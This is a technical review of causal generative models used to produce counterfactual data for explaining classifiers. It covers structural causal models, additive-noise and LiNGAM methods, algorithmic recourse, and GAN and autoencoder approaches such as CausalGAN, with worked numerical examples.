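# Learned causal generative models that produce counterfactual data to explain classifiers

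## Causal models, counterfactual data and classifier explanations

Counterfactual questions about an image classifier concern how its output would have differed if something about the pictured object had been different. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, give the example of a neural network that predicts gender from a photograph of a face. The network classifies a photographed woman without a beard as a woman, and the counterfactual question is how the prediction would have changed if she had had a beard.

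Answering this question requires a second photograph that doesn't exist, so researchers have to generate it. Painting hair on the chin may be enough to show the same person with a beard, but changing someone's age is harder. A woman thirty years older would probably have greyer hair and might wear glasses, so adding only wrinkles would not show her as she would look at that age. Working out what else changes requires a causal model of the things in the picture. Nobody knows the true model for faces, so since 2017 researchers have learned such models from data, using most of the main families of generative neural networks. They then test the classifier on the generated pictures.

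### Structural causal models

The usual formalism comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term:

x_k = f_k(pa_k, u_k)

Here pa_k denotes the parents (direct causes) of the variable x_k, f_k is its structural function (many papers say "mechanism"), and u_k is its exogenous noise, which holds everything about a case that the modelled causes leave out. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Most work on image counterfactuals assumes that the graph has no cycles and that the SCM is Markovian, meaning that the noise terms are mutually independent. Independence rules out hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. The definition has been stable for years, and *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising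 Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses the same one.

In a Markovian SCM, the joint distribution of the data splits into one factor per variable, P(x_k | pa_k), so a modeller can fit each equation separately (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020, *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*). An ordinary Bayesian network splits in the same way, but an SCM also gives each factor a causal meaning, so that if someone overrides one equation, the others stay the same.

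An intervention overrides an equation. The notation do(A = a) means that A is set to the value a regardless of its usual causes, which amounts to deleting the equation for A and every arrow into A. Parafita and Vitrià use a standard example to show how this differs from observation. The season affects both the chance of rain and a neighbour's sprinkler schedule, and rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet and slippery. Because the neighbour runs the sprinkler only in dry seasons, seeing it run is evidence about the season, but switching it on by hand is not. A counterfactual applies an intervention to a particular case, such as a summer day when it has not rained, the sprinkler has been on and the floor is slippery. Had someone turned the sprinkler off that day, the floor would have been dry, because there would still have been no rain.

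Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ranks questions in three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A generator trained only to match a collection of photographs can therefore be used to answer only questions of association, however realistic its pictures are. Questions about interventions or counterfactuals require experiments or assumptions about the causal structure.

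### A counterfactual in three steps

Take handwritten digits whose brightness depends on the thickness of the pen stroke, with the structural function

intensity = 10 × thickness + u

One digit has thickness 2 and intensity 25. What would its intensity have been at thickness 3?

Pearl's procedure begins with abduction, which infers the exogenous noise of the observed case. For this digit, u = 25 − 20 = 5, so it is 5 units brighter than its thickness accounts for. The next step, action, replaces the equation for thickness with a constant, do(thickness = 3). The last step, prediction, runs the altered model with the same noise and gives a brightness of 10 × 3 + 5 = 35.

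Without abduction, the same intervention describes digits in general. Suppose u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 across all digits. Setting thickness to 3 and drawing a new u each time produces intensities that average 30, many of them between 25 and 35. This is the right forecast for a thick digit nobody has seen yet, but it doesn't use the fact that this digit was unusually bright.

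The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016), by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, illustrates this with a drive home. A driver chooses a surface street over the freeway, spends an hour in traffic and concludes that the freeway would have been quicker. A sensible estimate of the freeway time has to take that hour into account, because it may indicate heavy traffic everywhere that night. A randomised experiment could measure the average time on each road but not this driver's freeway time that night, because nobody takes both roads at once. The same limit applies to the woman with the beard, so nobody can check a counterfactual photograph of a real person against the truth.

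When a variable lies between the cause and the outcome, changing the cause has to update that variable too. The textbook's model of exam results has encouragement X (time in an after-school programme), homework H = 0.5X + u_H, and score Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + u_Y, all in standard deviations from the mean. A student, Joe, has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, so abduction gives u_H = 0.75 and u_Y = 0.75. Doubling his homework, do(H = 2), raises his score to 1.9. Doubling his encouragement instead, to X = 1, raises his homework to 1.25 and his score to 1.95. Changing X in Joe's record but leaving H at 1 would give a score of 1.85, which omits the part of the effect that runs through homework.

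For linear models, Pearl derives a shortcut in *Causal inference in statistics*, a 2009 survey article that shares its title with the textbook. The counterfactual is the old outcome plus the coefficient times the change in the cause, which gives 25 + 10 × (3 − 2) = 35 for the digit. Outside linear models, the counterfactual depends on more than these quantities, and different SCMs can fit the same data perfectly while giving different counterfactuals. When the evidence about a case is incomplete, abduction returns a probability distribution over the possible noise values, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

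This report uses "causal counterfactual" for the result of these three steps. Other readings exist, and *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) uses one that leaves all the equations unchanged and attributes a change to different noise values.

### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

Research on explaining AI systems mostly uses the word for something else. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people who receive an automated decision what would have changed it. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Formally, they look for an altered input x′ close to the original x for which the classifier f returns a chosen output y′, by minimising

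λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and the search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The definition holds all variables outside the explanation constant.

The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for inputs with an average predicted score. Under a plain squared distance, the search set race, a variable coded 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. A distance that scaled each variable by its typical spread gave sensible statements, such as that one student would have had an average prediction with an exam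 score of 34. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and in effect treats the variables as independent.

The earlier digit has thickness 2 and intensity 25, so a classifier that labels a digit "bold" when its intensity exceeds 30 does not label it bold. The following four results are all correct, but they answer different questions about this classifier. A search for the smallest change that flips the label raises the intensity to just over 30 and leaves the thickness at 2. Changing only the thickness, from 2 to 3, keeps the intensity at 25, so the label stays the same. The causal counterfactual under do(thickness = 3) has intensity 35 and is bold. If the noise is symmetric around 0, a fresh sample under the same intervention is bold about half the time.

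The thickness-only edit is the one most likely to mislead. It shows that this classifier does not respond directly to thickness, but a reader might wrongly conclude that thicker digits would get the same label. In this world, making strokes thicker also makes them brighter. With classifiers learned from data, an edit that changes a cause and freezes its effects can also produce a combination that is rare in the training set. The classifier's output on such an input may reflect how it extrapolates more than how it treats realistic cases.

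Parafita and Vitrià object to explanations that start from the desired output. A search for a different prediction may alter several features together, some of them only because they usually accompany the feature that matters, and the change in prediction is then attributed to all of them. Choosing the intervention first and then observing the output avoids this problem.

Wachter and colleagues reasonably reply that variables can be treated as independent when a person is checking a credit file for mistakes, because correcting the income entry changes nothing else in the world. They also doubt that companies could build an accurate causal model linking variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, let alone explain it to the people concerned. They acknowledge that their method is weaker for images. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is often an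 adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern spread over many pixels that people can barely see. They suggest informally that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one.

Both meanings remain in use. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, call the shared name confusing and use a separate abbreviation for each meaning. The word "causal" in a title is little help in telling them apart. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), the causal model is the classifier itself, and any image that changes the classification counts as a counterfactual explanation, with images closer to the original considered better. This report uses "counterfactual explanation" for any altered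 input that shows what would change a classifier's output, whether or not a causal model of the data produced it.

### Attributes and images

To explain a classifier causally, one has to know how the classifier responds to an image and how the world produces images. Anyone with access to the classifier can run it on as many images as they like and read the scores, so in an SCM it is one more equation, y = C(x), with a known function and no noise. The process that produces the images has to be learned, because only a dataset of its past output is available.

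Researchers usually split that process in two. Attributes are named, labelled properties of the input, such as stroke thickness or hair colour, and they get ordinary structural functions of one another. A separate image mechanism, x = g(attributes, u_x), turns the attributes into pixels. Its noise u_x carries whatever the labels leave out, for a face perhaps the identity, the lighting and the background. A counterfactual for one picture then takes five steps:

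1. Recover the noise of each attribute that the intervention will affect.
2. Set the chosen attribute to its new value and recompute its effects, keeping their noise.
3. Recover u_x from the original picture and its original attributes.
4. Run the image mechanism with the new attributes and the old u_x.
5. Run the classifier on both pictures and compare the outputs.

The third step ties the result to the original picture. Parafita and Vitrià point out that many different faces share the same list of attributes. A generator that receives only the new attributes would therefore return a different person with a beard. This step is also the hardest, because a picture has thousands of pixels, while an attribute is a single number. Tabular data doesn't need the image steps, since the attributes are the classifier's input.

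The split lets researchers study the two parts separately. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) uses the attribute equations once to compute the effects of a change in age, then gives the same new attributes to two competing methods of altering the image. The split also requires someone to have named and labelled the relevant attributes beforehand. In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this requirement to divide the field into counterfactual generation, which takes the labels as given, and causal representation learning, which tries to discover the causal variables from the raw data.

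### Morpho-MNIST and CelebA

Two datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 × 28 pixels. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) added tools that measure the length and thickness of the stroke and the slant, width and height of the digit. To measure thickness, the software enlarges the image, finds the centre line of the stroke and doubles the average distance from that line to the edge. Other tools change the digits, for instance by thinning or thickening them.

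With tools that edit the digits directly, experimenters can impose whatever causal structure they like, as *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) notes. The most common choice comes from Pawlowski and colleagues, who made thickness a cause of intensity:

thickness t = 0.5 + u_T

intensity i = 191 × σ(0.5·u_I + 2t − 5) + 64

They drew u_T from a gamma distribution with mean 2 and u_I from a standard normal distribution. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, which keeps the intensity between 64 and 255. The noise of the image mechanism is an original MNIST digit, including its class and handwriting. The software redraws this digit at the required thickness and intensity.

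Under these equations, a digit with t = 2 and u_I = 0 has intensity 115, and increasing t to 4 would raise its intensity to 246. The same change in thickness would raise the intensity of a digit with u_I = 2 from 160 to 252, a much smaller increase, so no single brightness correction suits every digit. If an edit changed only the first digit's thickness and left its intensity at 115, the equations would allow the resulting image only if u_I = −8. That is eight standard deviations below the mean, so no dataset of this size would contain such an image.

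Because the true process is known, Pawlowski and colleagues could compare counterfactual images from three learned models with the correct ones. They increased the thickness of digits by 2. The first model, whose images ignored both thickness and intensity, left the picture unchanged and was off by 41.6 grey levels per pixel on average. The second drew the image from thickness and intensity but had no link between them, so it thickened the stroke at constant brightness and was off by 31.8. The third included a link from thickness to intensity, and its error was 17.6. The second model's counterfactuals were less accurate than the third's even though it fitted the images slightly better, with a higher bound on their likelihood and a smaller reconstruction error (4.26 against 4.43).

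CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the dataset, reports that a professional labelling company labelled each photograph for forty attributes, including eyeglasses, moustache, blond hair and "young". Researchers must assume a causal graph over these attributes, and they cannot check a generated counterfactual against a real one because no photograph exists of the same person at the same moment with one attribute changed.

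CelebA's attribute labels are unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators label faces independently and found at least 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face, agreement was essentially random. People can label beards consistently, yet in a manual audit of part of the dataset, the estimated error rate among faces marked as bearded reached 40%. A model trained on those labels will learn what a beard looks like partly from clean-shaven faces, and this error will affect its answer to Parafita and Vitrià's question.

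## Linear, Gaussian and additive-noise equations, 2006–2020

Researchers first fitted structural functions to tables of numbers, where each variable is a single column and there is no image mechanism to learn. A common shortcut is to assume an additive noise model, x = f(parents) + u, because ordinary regression of x on its parents then gives an estimate of f. The noise of a case is its residual, u = x − f(parents), so abduction takes one subtraction, as it did for the digit with thickness 2 and intensity 25.

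In the most familiar version, f is linear and u is Gaussian. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, attribute its popularity to linear models being well understood and easy to work with. But many real causal relationships are more or less nonlinear.

These assumptions affect whether data can show which of two variables causes the other, and whether data can determine a counterfactual when the causal graph is already known. Linear-Gaussian data cannot show the causal direction, but they can determine the counterfactual.

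### Which way the arrow points

Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The equation Y = 0.5X + U, where U has variance 0.75, fits this distribution exactly. So does X = 0.5Y + U′, in which Y causes X instead. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so a larger sample will not distinguish the two models. But if someone raises X by 1, Y rises by 0.5 under the first model and does not change under the second.

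Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, work through an example with three Gaussian variables T, X and Y, where every variance is 1 and every correlation is 0.5. Each of the six possible causal orders has a linear-Gaussian SCM that matches the data perfectly, but the counterfactuals differ. If a case has T = 1 and Y = 1, and T is set to −1, Y stays at 1 in the three orders that place Y before T. Y falls to 0 in the two orders that place T first. In the order X, T, Y, it falls only to 1/3, because X accounts for part of the correlation between T and Y.

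Non-Gaussian noise removes this ambiguity. Let X and U be uniform between −1 and 1, with Y = X + U. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual U, which has the same spread at every value of X. Regressing X on Y leaves a residual whose spread depends on Y. When Y = 0, X can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but when Y is close to 2, X must be close to 1. The residual is therefore independent of the regressor only in the true causal direction.

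Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) built the LiNGAM method on this fact in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*. The method assumes linear equations, no cycles, no hidden common causes, and independent noise terms that are all non-Gaussian. Every variable is then a weighted sum of the noise terms, and independent component analysis, a standard technique, can unmix such sums.

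Suppose the true model is X = e₁ and Y = 0.5X + e₂. The analysis finds combinations of X and Y that are independent of each other, but in arbitrary order and at arbitrary scale, so it might return −X + 2Y and 3X. LiNGAM first matches each combination to a variable that it contains. Since 3X does not contain Y, it is matched to X, and −X + 2Y is matched to Y. Dividing each combination by the coefficient of its matched variable gives X and Y − 0.5X. These are the noise terms e₁ and e₂, and the second shows that X enters the equation for Y with weight 0.5. With more variables, LiNGAM then finds an order in which no variable depends on a later one.

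Shimizu and colleagues tested the method, together with a procedure for deleting weak arrows, on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. With five variables and 1,000 samples, it kept 90.5% of the real arrows and deleted 87.7% of the false ones. With 10,000 samples, these figures rose to 97.1% and 92.6%. With ten variables and 1,000 samples, it kept 80.6% of the real arrows. Shimizu and colleagues also warned that observational data can contradict the model's assumptions but can never fully confirm them.

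Hoyer and colleagues showed that nonlinearity, like non-Gaussian noise, can reveal the direction of causation. Their procedure regresses y on x and tests whether the residuals are independent of x, then repeats this with the variables swapped. If only one direction passes, they accept it. If both pass, the direction cannot be determined from the data, and if neither passes, an additive noise model does not describe the data. They proved that, for smooth functions and densities that are positive everywhere, both directions can fit only if the function and the distributions of the cause and the noise satisfy a particular differential equation, which almost no combination does. The linear-Gaussian model is an exception, and when the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, only linear functions allow a reversal.

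They tried the procedure on three real datasets in which the direction is obvious:

| Data | p-value, correct direction | p-value, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser: length of an eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone shellfish: age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations: altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A low p-value counts against a direction. The procedure favoured the correct direction each time, but for altitude even the correct direction would be rejected at the 0.02 threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations. Checking every possible graph in this way is feasible only for up to about seven variables. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) studied how to learn whole graphs under the same assumption.

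### Why additive noise settles the counterfactual

None of this matters to someone who already has the graph. Han and colleagues give a short proof that two additive-noise models with the same graph and the same data must give the same counterfactual, even if the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

Let one model be y = f(x) + u, where x stands for the parents, and let the other be y = f̃(x) + ũ. In each model the noise is independent of the parents. The average of y at a given x is therefore f(x) + μ in one model and f̃(x) + μ̃ in the other, where μ and μ̃ are the average noise values. Both models match the same data, so these averages are equal:

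f(x) + μ = f̃(x) + μ̃

Hence f̃(x) = f(x) + c, where c = μ − μ̃ is the same number for every x. For an observed case, abduction in the second model gives

ũ = y − f̃(x) = u − c

If an intervention changes the parents to x′, the second model predicts

f̃(x′) + ũ = f(x′) + c + u − c = f(x′) + u

which is the first model's answer. The argument then passes down the graph from causes to effects. Each variable's parents have the same counterfactual values in both models, so the variable does too.

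Suppose a second model has intensity = 10 × thickness + 7 + u, where the noise u averages −7. For the digit with thickness 2 and intensity 25, u is −2 in this model and 5 in the original. At thickness 3, the second model predicts an intensity of 30 + 7 − 2 = 35, the same as the original model, because the lower u cancels the added 7.

The proof also requires finite averages and continuous functions. Another condition, which is easier to violate in practice, is that the counterfactual values of the parents must jointly lie within the range of the observed data. If the data contain ten-year-olds and people with doctorates but no ten-year-olds with doctorates, two models can fit perfectly and still disagree about such a child. ImageCFGen, a neural network method for producing counterfactual images, relies on similar assumptions.

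Even when the data determine a unique counterfactual, it can be hard to estimate. Han and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on artificial datasets generated by randomly drawn additive noise models. Given a new dataset, one case and an intervention, it predicts a distribution for the counterfactual outcome without first choosing a graph. They compared it with seven other methods on seven synthetic benchmarks in which the data determine both the graph and the counterfactual. None of the methods received the true graph. With 2,000 observed cases, the transformer had the lowest error on six of the seven benchmarks. On two of those six, however, its typical error was 0.93 and 1.20, compared with 1.36 and 1.37 for assuming that the outcome would not change. For the three Gaussian variables with six possible orders, its predictions moved towards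 the right mixture of answers as the sample grew, and correctly remained spread over several values.

### When the noise does not simply add

Suppose the true equation is Y = (1 + A) · U, where A is 0 or 1 and U is standard normal. One case has A = 0 and Y = 2, so its noise is U = 2. If A had been 1, Y would have been (1 + 1) × 2 = 4.

The average of Y is 0 whether A is 0 or 1, so an additive model fitted to this data has a regression function of zero everywhere, even with unlimited data. The residual of this case is 2, and the model predicts that Y would still have been 2 under A = 1. That prediction is wrong, although the regression estimated the averages perfectly. Comparing average effects would not reveal the error, because changing A has no effect on the average of Y in either the model or the true mechanism.

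The spread of the residuals does reveal it. Their standard deviation is 1 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 1, so they depend on A. The test that Hoyer and colleagues use would detect this with enough data, but may miss it with limited data. They point out that the variance of shell length in the abalone dataset depends on age, yet the additive model passed their test on 500 shells.

A location-scale model allows for changing spread:

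x = m(parents) + s(parents) · u, with s > 0

Abduction subtracts m and divides by s, so the counterfactual keeps the case the same number of standard deviations above or below the average. In the example, Y = 2 is two standard deviations above average when A = 0. The corresponding value when A = 1 is 4, which is the correct answer. For a given graph, this model also determines the counterfactual uniquely if the variances are finite. Two versions that fit the same data can differ only by shifting and rescaling u, and both changes cancel when the counterfactual is computed. The condition s > 0 is necessary because without it, Y could equal U when A = 0 and −2U when A = 1. That model produces the same data, since the normal distribution is symmetric, but its counterfactual is −4.

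Another extension puts a curve on top of the sum:

x = g(f(parents) + u)

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2008) proposed this post-nonlinear model in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models* to find the direction of causal arrows. If g is invertible, abduction inverts g and then subtracts f. The Morpho-MNIST equation for intensity has this form. When thickness rises from 2 to 4, a digit with intensity 160 rises to 252, while the average intensity rises by about 128. An additive model of the raw intensities would add that amount to every digit, which would raise this one to 288, above the maximum pixel value of 255.

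Additive, location-scale and invertible post-nonlinear equations are all bijective mechanisms, because for fixed parents each value of x corresponds to exactly one noise value.

### Causal constraints on counterfactual explanations

*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) brought additive equations into the search for counterfactual explanations. A search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed might produce a recommendation that someone get a master's degree without getting older. Penalising unlikely inputs doesn't prevent this, because many people of the same age have a master's degree.

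Their remedy changes the distance that the search minimises. A feature with no modelled causes should stay close to its original value, as before. A feature v that has modelled causes should instead stay close to what its equation predicts from their new values:

distance for v = Dist(new value of v, f(new values of v's parents))

The original value of v does not appear in this formula, so the person's own noise has no effect on the result. For the digit with thickness 2 and intensity 25, raising the thickness to 3 pulls the intensity towards 30, the average for that thickness, whereas the causal counterfactual is 35. Even if the thickness stays at 2, the formula pulls the intensity from 25 down to 20. Mahajan and colleagues show that their distance agrees with the expected change on average over cases. It can still be wrong for a single case, so the results respect the causal relationships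 between features but are not causal counterfactuals.

Mahajan and colleagues deliberately depart from Pearl's interventions. An intervention on a person's rent would cut its link to income, but they keep the link because in reality people cannot choose a rent above their income.

The full equations are seldom available, so the method has two variants that don't need them. One adds penalties for breaking simple rules, such as that age cannot fall. The other learns from users who label proposed changes as feasible or not. All versions use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses each input into a short code and a decoder that turns the code back into an input. Here the decoder produces the altered input.

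The experiments used a three-feature simulation, a simulated dataset about Sangiovese grapes and the Adult census data, in which the classifier predicts high or low income. Mahajan and colleagues selected 15,691 people from the census data so that younger people tended to have high incomes, which would push a purely statistical method towards making people younger. Their comparison method, CEM, uses an autoencoder to keep changes close to the data distribution. All methods nearly always achieved the requested classification. CEM scored zero for respecting the causal rule in the three-feature simulation and about 40% on the other two datasets, and the new methods scored higher on all three. The version that learns from users reached nearly 80% on the age rule after 100 labels.

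These scores measure the same rules that the new methods were trained to follow, so they provide little evidence about relationships outside the rules. In one published example, the original person is an unmarried 41-year-old blue-collar worker with some college education, whose race the dataset records as "Other". CEM suggested a master's degree at age 41 or 40. The rule-based method correctly added years along with the degree, but all three of its suggestions also made the person white, married and a white-collar worker. The rule covered only age and education, and nothing stopped the search from changing race.

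### Recourse with uncertain equations

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person on how to change an unfavourable decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants the easiest action that would get the loan approved. In causal terms, this action is an intervention whose counterfactual result the classifier accepts. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) studied recourse when the causal graph is known but the equations are not.

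Karimi and colleagues begin with two models that agree on all observations and experiments but give different counterfactuals. X₁ is a fair coin flip, and X₂ equals X₁ or 0, depending on a second flip. The noise U₃ takes each whole number from 0 to K with equal probability. When X₁ and X₂ differ, X₃ copies X₂ if U₃ = 0 and copies X₁ otherwise. When X₁ and X₂ are equal, X₃ is U₃ in model A and K − U₃ in model B. The models agree on all data because both expressions are uniform over the same numbers. For a person with values (1, 0, 0), abduction gives U₃ = 0 in both models. Had X₁ been 0, X₃ would have been 0 in model A and K in model B. If K means approval and 0 means refusal, changing X₁ to 0 gets this person approved in model B but has no effect in model A. They conclude that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations, unless the action has no downstream effects.

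Their first response keeps additive Gaussian noise but stops relying on a single fitted function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and after seeing data it gives both an estimate of f and a measure of uncertainty at every input. The counterfactual becomes a normal distribution, whose mean is the person's estimated noise plus the estimated f at the new inputs. The method then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

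average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and γ sets a safety margin.

The variance formula gives too large a value for small changes. It adds the uncertainty about the noise to the uncertainty about f as if they were independent, but overestimating f for a person means underestimating that person's noise by the same amount. If nothing changes, the two errors cancel and the variance should be zero, but the formula gives twice the variance of the estimated noise.

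The second response drops all assumptions about the form of the equations. A conditional variational autoencoder learns each variable's distribution given its parents, using a decoder that takes the parents and a random code z. The decoder resembles a structural function with z as its noise, so one can infer z for a person and reuse it to compute counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues call the results "pseudo-counterfactuals" because they know of no proof that such a model recovers the true equations. Their main proposal estimates an action's effect on a subpopulation rather than on an individual. The subpopulation consists of people who share the features that the action cannot affect. They hold those features fixed, draw a fresh z for each variable the action can affect, and average the classifier's score over the results. The data determine this effect if the graph is known and there is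 no hidden confounding.

They tested the methods on three simulated worlds with three variables each, using 100 people per world and γ = 2. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that would have worked under the true equations.

| Method | Linear equations | Nonlinear, additive noise | Non-additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear regression | 100 | 54 | 98 |
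| Kernel (nonlinear) regression | 90 | 91 | 70 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Autoencoder, inferred z | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Autoencoder, subpopulation | 89 | 98 | 100 |

Linear regression did badly on the nonlinear equations, but it reached 98% in the world with non-additive noise, where its assumptions are also false. The measure records only whether the person ends up on the right side of the threshold, so a badly wrong counterfactual can still count as a success. The subpopulation method's perfect score fell to 94%, just below the 95% of the autoencoder with inferred z, when Karimi and colleagues replaced their gradient-based search with a search over a grid of possible actions.

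A larger simulation used seven variables, including age, education, income and savings, with hand-written equations loosely modelled on German credit data. With logistic regression as the classifier, recommendations from linear regression worked for 19% of people, those from kernel regression for 41%, those from the subpopulation method for 94% and those from the Gaussian process for 100%. Part of this gap comes from the safety margin. The two regression methods look for the smallest change that just crosses the threshold, so a slight error leaves the person refused. The probabilistic methods also failed more often when a lower γ reduced the margin. The margin makes the recommended changes larger. As a percentage of each feature's range, the average change was 15.8 with the true equations, 18.0 with the Gaussian process and 23.7 with the subpopulation method.

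The choice between individual and subpopulation advice also depends on what the noise represents. If it represents lasting facts about the applicant, which will be the same at the next application, the individual counterfactual is the right target. A fresh draw of the noise is more appropriate when it represents circumstances that may have changed by then, such as the state of the economy. Karimi and colleagues note that both kinds of noise can occur in one model, and since each equation is fitted separately, a modeller can choose for each variable.

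## GANs and autoencoders for counterfactual images, 2017–2022

Additive equations work badly on pixels. An additive model of digit images would learn the average image for each stroke thickness and treat the rest of each image as a residual. To thicken a particular 7, it would add the difference between the average thick digit and the average thin digit, which is a grey smudge that doesn't resemble any digit. The right change depends on where the 7's strokes are, so the noise u_x in the image mechanism x = g(attributes, u_x) has to interact with the attributes. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers learned such mechanisms mainly with GANs and variational autoencoders.

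### Two ways to learn an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained with opposing objectives. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training improves D's estimates while adjusting G so that D gives generated images a high probability of being real. Ideally, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and D can do no better than output 1/2 for every image. GANs can produce realistic images, but their training is often unstable and may end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few typical images. A GAN can draw samples but, as Komanduri and colleagues point out, it cannot compute how probable a given image is. A plain GAN also has no way to recover z from an image.

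A variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder–decoder pair that Mahajan and colleagues used on tables, does have a backward step. For an image x, the encoder gives a probability distribution q over short codes z. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to p(z), so that decoding a random code gives a plausible image. Together they form a lower bound on the log-probability of the image. Simple VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures.

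Both GANs and autoencoders can take attributes a as an additional input. A conditional generator G(z, a) has the same form as the image mechanism in a causal model, with z in place of the exogenous noise.

### CausalGAN

In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) built the causal graph into the generator, assuming that the graph is known and that there is no hidden confounding. Each attribute has a small network that takes the outputs of its parents' networks and its own random noise as inputs. If gender is a cause of moustaches, one network turns noise into a gender, and another turns that gender and separate noise into the presence or absence of a moustache. Together, the networks form an SCM. To intervene on an attribute, one replaces its network's output with a constant and runs the rest as before.

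GAN training only compares generated data with observed data, but it can still produce correct interventions because intervening on a variable in a Markovian SCM only removes that variable's factor from the joint distribution. Two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution have the same factors, so they produce the same distribution under every intervention.

Kocaoglu and colleagues first tried to train the attributes and the image together, but after 20,000 steps the network had not learned to generate faces. They then split training into two stages.

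The first stage trains the *causal controller*, which generates nine CelebA attributes: young, male, eyeglasses, bald, moustache, smiling, lipstick, mouth slightly open and narrow eyes. Ordinary GAN training is poorly suited to yes-or-no values, so this stage uses a variant, the Wasserstein GAN. About 96% of the controller's outputs were within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and all outputs were rounded before being passed on.

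Kocaoglu and colleagues measured how well the model fit the data by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in the data. The distance levelled off at about 0.14 for their graph, which wrongly treats age and gender as independent. It fell to nearly zero for a graph with an arrow between every two attributes, and also for the same graph with every arrow reversed. In the reversed graph, moustaches are a cause of gender, so giving people moustaches would turn some women into men. Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore warn that a model with wrong arrows can have correct conditional distributions but wrong interventional ones.

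The second stage trains a conditional image generator with a discriminator and two further networks, the *labeler* and the *anti-labeler*. The labeler learns to estimate attributes from real photographs, and the generator's loss falls when the labeler detects the specified attributes in a generated image. With only this reward, the generator could produce the same face with glasses whenever the controller specifies eyeglasses. The anti-labeler learns to estimate the specified attributes from generated images, and the generator's loss rises when the anti-labeler does this well. Producing one face for every eyeglasses input would make its task trivial, so the generator has to vary its faces.

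### The theorem and its conditions

Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that the best possible generator draws images from the correct distribution for each attribute value. Take one yes-or-no attribute that is present in a fraction ρ of images, and suppose that the discriminator, labeler and anti-labeler are all optimal. Apart from a constant, the generator's loss is then

KL(p_data ‖ ½(p_data + p_G)) + (1 − ρ) · KL(p_G⁰ ‖ p_data⁰) + ρ · KL(p_G¹ ‖ p_data¹)

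Here p_data and p_G are the distributions of real and generated images, and the superscripts 0 and 1 restrict them to images without and with the attribute. None of the three terms can be negative, so the loss is lowest when all three are zero, which requires the generated images to match the real ones for each value of the attribute. The proof needs the anti-labeler, whose loss supplies part of the last two terms. An optimal generator with a perfect controller then samples correctly under any intervention on the attributes.

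This guarantee requires a correct causal graph, in which the attributes cause the image, and training that reaches the optimum. Every combination of attributes must also have a positive probability in the data, because otherwise the data contain no examples to learn it from. CelebA violates this condition because women with moustaches have probability zero in it.

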